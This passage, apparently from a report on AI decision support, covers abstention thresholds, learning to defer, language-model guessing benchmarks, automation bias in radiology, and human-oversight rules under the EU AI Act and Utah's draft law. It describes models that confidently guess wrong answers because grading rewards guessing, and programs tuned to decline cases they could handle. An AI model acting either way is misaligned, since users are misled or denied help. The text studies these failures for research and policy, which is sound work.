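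Statisticians have fixed the method for some kinds of shift. If they know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. If the right answers arrive soon after the predictions, they can keep adjusting the cutoff to correct for recent misses. Neither fix helps much with an unnoticed change, or with a disease such as cancer, where a hospital may learn of a missed diagnosis only years later.

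### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, can test whether an input resembles the training data. Some detectors use the model's confidence, on the theory that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Others measure how far the numbers the model computes internally for a new input are from those it computed for the training examples. The developer then chooses a cutoff, for example one that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs.

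Suppose such a detector flags 18 of the 20 unforeseen cases in the example and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the 950 ordinary cases that the program would have decided. If people take over all the flagged cases, the total cost falls from 730 to about 420. But if there were only one unforeseen case, the false alarms would cost about twice as much as the detector saved. A developer who doesn't know how common unforeseen cases are can't calculate whether the detector is worth having.

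The detector also has to recognise things that nobody could show it during training. Zhen Fang and colleagues published theorems in 2022 on when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang 2024) gives a fuller theory. In several settings, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, however much familiar data it has. One obstacle is overlap, where an unfamiliar thing can produce the same input as a familiar one, so the detector cannot tell them apart. On the screens at Thule, the moon's echoes looked just like those of nearer missiles, so a detector working from the same picture could not have distinguished them.

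Fang also found that some of the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and described conditions under which detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detectors work reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. They distinguish a strict standard, which requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough whatever the data are like, from a looser one that lets the number depend on the data. Several negative results become positive under the looser standard. This is encouraging for research, but a developer still cannot know in advance how many examples will be enough.

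A program can also be dangerously wrong about familiar inputs. The pneumonia data included many asthmatics, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have accepted the next one, and the model would have rated that patient low-risk. Detection is better suited to cases where the input itself has changed, such as a retinal photograph from a new type of camera.

### Deferring to someone who would do better

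The worked example assumed that people decide every referred case correctly. But the cases that are hard for a program are often hard for doctors too. Suppose doctors would be wrong on 28 per cent of the 50 riskiest cases, compared with 30 per cent for the program. Referring them would cost 50 for the referrals and 280 for the doctors' errors, a total of 330. Letting the program decide them costs 300. A better rule is to refer a case only if

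p(program wrong) × (cost of an error) > cost of a referral + p(person wrong) × (cost of an error)

With the costs in the example, the program's chance of error has to exceed the doctor's by more than 5 percentage points.

To apply this rule, a system must estimate the person's likely accuracy as well as the program's. Researchers call this learning to defer. A well-known medical example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and its partners described in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic program and does not analyse the X-rays itself. Its developers needed only the diagnostic program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient. From these, CoDoC learned for which ranges of scores the program was more reliable than clinicians. It then accepted the program's answer when the score fell within those ranges and otherwise deferred to a clinician.

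On records from British breast screening, CoDoC would have produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing no more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' work by 66 per cent. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of the five commercial programs tested. The researchers calculated these results from old records of clinicians who did not know that a program might decide some of the cases. Doctors who receive only the difficult cases may become better or worse at them, and the system's estimates would then be out of date.

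A later German study of about 463,000 women, published in 2025, tested a related idea in ordinary practice. The software labelled some mammograms as clearly normal, warned radiologists who were about to dismiss a highly suspicious one, and gave no verdict on those in between. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and recalled no more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference may come from which women's images they used it for, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The study supports abstention as a way to assist doctors, but radiologists still read every mammogram, so it did not test leaving the clear cases to the software alone.

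### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but many rarely do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Language models make errors partly because some facts have no pattern to learn. A model can work out the spelling of a rarely seen word from the spelling of others, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated model that has finished only its first stage of training must make errors on such facts, at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20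 per cent wrong. Other programs can avoid these errors. For example, a simple program with a calculator and a list of known facts could answer only what it could calculate or look up, and otherwise reply that it didn't know.

Later training could teach a model to do the same, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty, even when p is tiny. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

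They propose changing the marking and telling the model about it. The instructions would set a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 50 per cent the penalty is 1, and for 90 per cent it is 9. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. In the worked example, the program should act when it is at least 95 per cent sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 19. That is also what the example's costs imply, since acting saves the referral cost of 1 if the answer is right and costs an extra 19 if it is wrong.

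The mathematics proves that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing, but not how much of actual models' guessing comes from grading. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included problems with missing details, false premises, outdated information and answers that nobody knows. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training had concentrated. This would be expected if the training mainly rewarded reaching a final answer, though other causes are possible.

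The models may also have more information about their limits than their answers show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still failed to abstain, and it describes a method that made them abstain more often. If this holds generally, better training or prompting could get models to decline more of the problems they can't solve without giving them new knowledge. Both studies date from 2025 and used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

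### How often leading models guess

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge. Models answer difficult questions from memory, with instructions to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. The revised October 2026 version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

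Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it can be high for a model that makes few mistakes overall. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

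Models of similar ability differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers have considerable control over it. The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59 per cent is harder to interpret, because the set of questions a model misses changes as it learns more answers, and it may be more likely to guess on those that remain.

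The figures also depend heavily on the questions and on how the rate is defined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 per cent for that model on the older version of the test, and the company warns against comparing the two versions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its own published "hallucination rate" for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 per cent on the day of the launch. That is so far from 51 per cent that the two companies must be counting different things. Neither figure measures the share of wrong answers that ordinary users receive, since users ask easier questions and many chatbots can search the web.

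### The price of caution

Gemini 4 Argon's low rate has a drawback. The table shows roughly what three models did with every 100 questions, calculated from the accuracy, guessing rates and net scores in Artificial Analysis's October article and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A right answer earns one point, and the last two columns give the total under two penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Total if an error costs 1 | Total if an error costs 9 |
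|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | −88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | −29 |

If an error does only as much harm as a right answer does good, Claude Fable 5.2 is easily the best choice. It guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer, but it had fewer such questions than the others. If an error does nine times as much harm, both Claude models do worse than a program that never answers, and Argon is the only one worth using. This comparison is a little unfair to the others, since nobody told them that errors would be so harmful. A guessing rate that is acceptable in a tool that suggests things to look up can be dangerous in one that sets doses.

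A test can also reward too much caution. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they originally tested, because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the avoidance of guessing separately in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy twice the weight.

The cost of an abstention depends on what happens to the case next. If the nearest specialist has a long waiting list, a referral in the worked example might cost 5 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 25 per cent. Referring the 50 riskiest cases would still save a little, costing 530 in total against 580 for acting on everything, but referring 200 would cost 1,160. A clinic that copied the 5 per cent threshold from a well-staffed hospital would still refer the right 50 patients in this example,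 but it would also refer any patient with a 10 or 20 per cent chance of error, and those referrals would cost more than they saved. Extra referrals also lengthen the queue for everyone, including the patients who need the specialist most.

The costs of declining a case are easy to overlook. A wrong answer may lead to a complaint or an investigation, while a person turned away by a chatbot may just ask a less reliable source or do nothing. Developers who are held responsible only for visible errors therefore have a reason to make the program decline too often. They can check for this by having people decide a random sample of the declined cases and measuring how often the program's answer would have been right. If it would have been right 99 per cent of the time, the program is declining cases it could have handled.

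A program that cannot judge a case can often do something more useful than refer the whole case. It can ask for a missing fact about the patient, or give the part of the answer it is sure of. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and possibly useful answer about Kalai's birthday. If the user or developer states how confident the model must be before it answers, the same model could serve for both a quiz and a pharmacy. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model adjusts to this target by comparing its right and wrong answers at several settings, such as 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

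## Human supervision

When a program asks a person for help, the outcome depends on the person's response. In Austin, for example, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Other programs wait for approval before each action, or act alone while somebody watches. The evidence on these arrangements is mixed, and some protect much less than they seem to.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. The paper judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, so a person who watches but reduces neither is not an effective supervisor.

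### Where the person comes in

A supervisor may have to approve each action before it happens. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, a licensed practitioner still authorises every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Approval gives the supervisor a chance to stop any error, but it takes the most labour, and a supervisor who has approved hundreds of good outputs may stop reading them.

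A supervisor who can only interrupt the program has a harder job, because the program continues unless the person acts. Uber's test driver in Tempe was in this position. Such a supervisor may have only a few seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs.

Review afterwards suits actions that somebody can undo. A bank can unblock a card that a program blocked by mistake, but a nurse can't take back an injection. Later review also reveals patterns that no single case shows, such as the large share of sepsis cases that the model at the University of Michigan missed.

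In the fourth arrangement, people handle only the cases that the program escalates. This takes the least labour, but they never see the errors in cases it does not escalate.

Organisations often need several kinds of supervision at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish supervision of single outputs in real time, of the system's overall performance, and of its compliance with rules and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report but could not fix the underlying fault alone. A safety officer might notice that false alarms were increasing, and a committee might then restrict the program to certain patients.

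### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions on which the 2026 framework builds. The supervisor must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the remedy, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. That control includes being able to pay attention. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the arrangement fails this condition, however conscientious the supervisor is.

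A supervisor can meet most of these conditions and still fail. The driver in Tempe could see the road and could brake, but was watching a television show. Waymo's remote assistant was attentive enough to reply, and the car followed the reply, but the assistant had misjudged the scene. At Thule, according to Smith, an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

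A supervisor who sees only the program's output and the data behind it is likely to miss what the program missed. For example, a doctor who checked Mycin's prescription for cholera on a screen that listed only bacteria and antibiotics would think tetracycline a reasonable choice. A doctor at the bedside would also see that the patient was dangerously dehydrated. Supervisors therefore need a source of information that the program lacks, as NORAD's staff had.

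Taking away a supervisor's power may also weaken their sense of responsibility. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured people's feelings, not how many crashes they could prevent, but a person who feels unable to affect the result has little reason to look closely.

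Even a supervisor who catches many errors can also introduce some. Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases, and the supervisor corrects a share c of its wrong outputs but spoils a share f of its right ones. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the supervisor corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 1 per cent of the right ones, the results for three programs are as follows.

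| Program's error rate | Errors left uncorrected | Errors the supervisor adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.99% | 1.49% |

The same person greatly improves the worst program, makes almost no difference to the second and makes the best one worse. The calculation counts all errors equally, but some errors are often more harmful than others. For example, a pharmacist who stops one fatal dose and delays several safe ones has done more good than harm.

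### Smith's dilemma and Bainbridge's ironies

Smith argued in 1985 that designers who want to be confident of what a system will do have a reason to keep people out of it, because nobody can prove much about how people will behave. But people also catch mistakes that the designers did not foresee, as they did in 1960 when a US early-warning system reported the rising moon as a missile attack. Designers therefore have to give up some predictability if they want somebody to be able to correct the system's errors.

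Smith's example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where the design allowed the operators to intervene and their intervention made things worse. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling.

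A common way to account for operators is to specify how the machine will respond to each thing they might do. Smith objected that such a specification describes the machine's internal behaviour, such as raising the voltage on a line, and leaves out its purpose, such as launching a missile only if an attack is real. He thought people and computers had to work properly as one system. Operators can also cause false alarms. Smith mentions one who mistakenly loaded a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to go into service.

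In some systems, designers can ease the dilemma by letting people move the system only towards a safe state. A passenger who can stop a driverless car at the kerb, but can't make it speed up, adds little unpredictability. This doesn't help if nobody knows which state is safe. At Three Mile Island, the operators mistakenly thought they were making the reactor safer.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervision is often worst where it matters most. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. They lose skill because they no longer do the work, yet the failures are likely to be unusual and difficult. And if a computer was given the task because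 it decides faster or better than people can, an operator can't check its decisions in real time.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Better programs make errors rarer, so their supervisors may miss a larger share of those that remain. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

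### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

**Automation bias** is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, while showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

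| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to a real product, whose mistakes might be more or less obvious. The radiologists also saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

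A newer British study used a commercial program and did measure unaided performance. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The program had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. Their eyes also settled slightly less often on the images of cancers that the program had missed.

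The readers sometimes overruled the program. With AI, they cleared 39 per cent of 14 normal cases that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, up from 21 per cent without it. A reader can examine and reject a wrong mark, but gets no cue when a mark is missing. The study was small, and every reader worked without AI first, so something else may have changed between the rounds. The researchers also chose far more difficult cases than a screening clinic would see.

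False alarms mislead some doctors, particularly inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulges in blood vessels on brain scans, with and without AI. When the program wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced doctors rated the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced doctors did so in 63 per cent of readings both with and without AI.

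These experiments show what happens when the program is wrong, but a program that is usually right can still improve results overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and distinguished the two groups better with AI. A large Swedish trial has since found that screening with AI also detects more cancers.

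### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The advice was sound for half of the doctors, while the other half had advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

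The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. Correct advice greatly increased their chance of being right.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians, found that those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and those with only their usual resources 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with usual resources. The physicians with access to the model could therefore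 have gained much more from it than they did.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. We would expect this, because a more accurate AI leaves a person more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

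Their result is a good reason not to assume that a person and a program together will outperform either one alone. It is a weaker argument against supervision for safety, because the experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly measured average performance. A supervisor might lower the average slightly while preventing a few disasters.

### Designs that help

One promising design has people make their own judgement before they see the program's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. With these designs, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown a suggestion with an explanation. However, people least liked the designs that reduced this error most,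 which may tempt companies to leave those designs out.

Judging first can also lead supervisors to reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional opinion agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, the design raises c, the share of errors the supervisor corrects, but can also raise f. It is most useful when a program's errors are common or dangerous enough to justify losing some good advice.

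With language models, it may matter less whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before giving their own. A 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians an AI system that pointed out where its diagnosis agreed with theirs and where it differed. Accuracy was 85 per cent for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent for those who gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The difference between the first two was not significant. Showing clinicians where the opinions conflicted may have helped more than controlling which came first.

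Researchers are still working out when to show people a program's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms first without AI and then with it. Some changed their ratings because the AI pointed out something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which is a weaker reason to be more confident. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that a Dutch team is comparing AI marks that appear immediately with marks that appear only on request.

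*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a program's outputs don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A plausible explanation may persuade a doctor without giving them a way to test it. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch recommended displaying the program's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A trial described in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is testing colour-coded confidence signals together with a reminder of the model's typical accuracy. Confidence signals can help only if the program is less confident when it is wrong.

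Developers can also change which errors reach the supervisor. After the British study, the researchers advised companies to reduce the number of cancers their programs miss, because readers can dismiss false marks, but they did not want more marks overall. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. Simply making a program more sensitive would usually produce more marks, so meeting both requests may require a better program.

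Weapons are rare in luggage, so airports insert artificial images of them into X-rays of real bags. This gives screeners practice at finding weapons and lets managers measure how often they do. A hospital could similarly put known errors among the program outputs that doctors check, provided that it removed them before they could affect a patient. The hospital could then measure how often doctors catch errors instead of assuming a rate.

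### Loss of skill

A supervisor who is competent when a program is introduced may become less so. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations they performed without it in the three months afterwards.

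Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the decline. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after the program was introduced, or the doctors may have been busier. The period is also short for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the program directing their attention and searched less carefully without it. Whether the doctors lost skill or searched less carefully, a patient examined while the clinic's software was out of service would face a greater chance of a missed growth.

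Gaube and colleagues describe the broader dilemma that using AI can destroy the expertise needed to supervise it. People get less practice and may no longer learn from their own mistakes. The loss may go unnoticed until the program stops working. In a 2023 case study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm that discovered how much its staff had forgotten only after it stopped using the software that had done part of their work.

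Regular practice without the program should slow the loss of skill, and would also show how well people still work alone. But patients treated during this practice do not get the program's help. Trainees are a harder problem, because they may never acquire the skill.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Laws increasingly require human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, how independently it operates and the context in which it is used. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to carry out.

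Under Article 14, the design must enable supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

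These duties were postponed, along with others in the Act. They begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 deals well with the supervisor's knowledge and power but is weaker on motive and attention. Its requirement that supervisors be aware of automation bias is modest, given that flawed advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had trained in critical evaluation. Requiring two people to confirm a match helps if they judge independently, but each may rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they applied their framework to a hiring system, because it had two official overseers whose shares of the responsibility were unclear.

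The article also does not set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A company could provide a clear display, a trained operator and a stop button, and still not know whether the operator would notice a serious mistake. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult for regulators to test, because legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measurements.

### Utah's draft law

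Utah's draft is narrower and in some ways stricter. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy worked with state representative Dave Shallenberger and published it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. It had no bill number, and the office was asking for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act before a provider reviews its work if it follows an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or prescribe drugs without meaningful review.

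A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges each output with the particular patient in mind, does so before the patient receives it, and has the power to change or reject it. The draft lists five things that do not count as meaningful review.

| Not a meaningful review | Why it gives little protection |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of the outputs | Nobody checks the rest |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | The harm may already have happened |
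| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | Nobody judges the advice |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | An inattentive clinician approves everything |
| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | The clinician can't judge the output |

Under these rules, neither being able to interrupt the program nor reviewing its outputs afterwards would be enough. Escalating cases to a person would count as meaningful review only for those cases. The last exclusion is the most valuable because it covers the conditions in which approval becomes a formality, but it is the hardest to apply. A doctor who checks 300 outputs in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. That may be plenty for some types of prescription but far too little for others, so a regulator would need evidence about each type.

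The definition can also be met without catching errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment looked at each woman's mammogram and could reject any suggestion, yet most followed the wrong ones. A hurried click is also hard to classify. It could count as the decision that makes a system assistive, but not as the meaningful review without which a system is autonomous. Nonalgorithmic's account does not explain which class would then apply.

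Systems classified as directive or autonomous could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state that subjects the company to regular audits. For every AI tool, hospitals would also have to record which patients they use it on, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who is told when it fails.

The draft's liability rules follow the same division. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the law would presume that they met the standard of care, unless something the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before a clinician's review, whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of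 those responsible. The state agreements could not waive this liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes the office's aim as a rule that "puts responsibility where the real decision was made".

Liability also affects how supervisors behave. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. Without AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleeding, 72.9 per cent did, but only 48.8 per cent did when they were also told that half of the system's flags were false alarms. Radiologists who expect such verdicts have a reason to agree with a flag they believe is wrong. The draft might strengthen that reason, because its presumption protects a clinician who follows a wrong output, and Nonalgorithmic mentions no similar protection for one who rejects a correct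 output.

A second experiment suggests that radiologists have a legal reason to read a scan before seeing the AI's result. About 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

### Can weak supervision be worse than none?

In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He argues that the policies give governments a justification for using faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person who makes the final decision, and that they shift blame to that person. In the Tempe crash, the driver had chosen to watch television, but Uber had chosen to remove the second employee from the car. Federal investigators listed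 Uber's poor safety management among the causes, yet prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Defenders of oversight reply that imperfect review still catches errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. One of the best comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a program to show some wrong risk scores. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that the hotline's staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they had not been told of the fault. The staff had other information about the families that the fault did not affect.

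The two sides are partly making different comparisons. In the British mammography study, readers with AI found 39 per cent of the cancers the program had missed. Compared with letting the program read alone, those readers would save lives. But the same readers had found 71 per cent of these cancers without the program, so on these cases the combination was worse than the practice it would replace. Whether it would be worse overall depends on how many other cancers the program helps them find. Green's criticism applies when officials approve a program because a person will check it, but never measure how well people check it or how well they did before.

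Green's remedy is to require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that people can supervise it as proposed, before they deploy it. The public could then review that evidence. The evidence would be hard to produce for a new program, since nobody has supervised it yet, but an agency could start by testing the intended supervisors on past cases with known errors. If the supervisors caught few of the errors, the agency would have to improve the program or the supervision, or restrict the program to cases where an uncaught error would do little harm.

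## Releasing a program in stages

In a **staged release**, an organisation expands a new program's use or independence in steps, taking each step only if the results of the last one justify it. This lets the organisation start gathering evidence while the program can do little harm. Drug companies similarly give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients.

### From silent trial to independent operation

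| Stage | What the program does | What people check | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Processes live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Its output against what actually happened | It is accurate on current cases, including for groups at special risk |
| Approval of every case | Proposes actions | Every proposal, before it takes effect | It makes few serious errors, and reviewers catch known ones |
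| Sampled review | Acts alone | A sample of its actions, afterwards | Errors in the sample are rare, and people fare no worse than before |
| Independent operation | Acts alone | Overall results, complaints and accidents | Results stay good |

In a **silent trial**, the people making decisions don't see what the program recommends. Unlike a test on old records, the trial shows how well the program works on current data, with missing entries and new equipment. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a model that predicted from ultrasound scans which babies had an obstructed kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent trial, which is no better than guessing. Because the trial was silent, no baby's treatment depended on these predictions. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they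 corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial cases.

A silent trial can't show what happens once people act on the output. The pneumonia model would have passed one, because asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors will follow wrong advice. The organisation can only find that out once doctors start approving the program's proposals, so at that stage it has to measure their performance as well as the program's.

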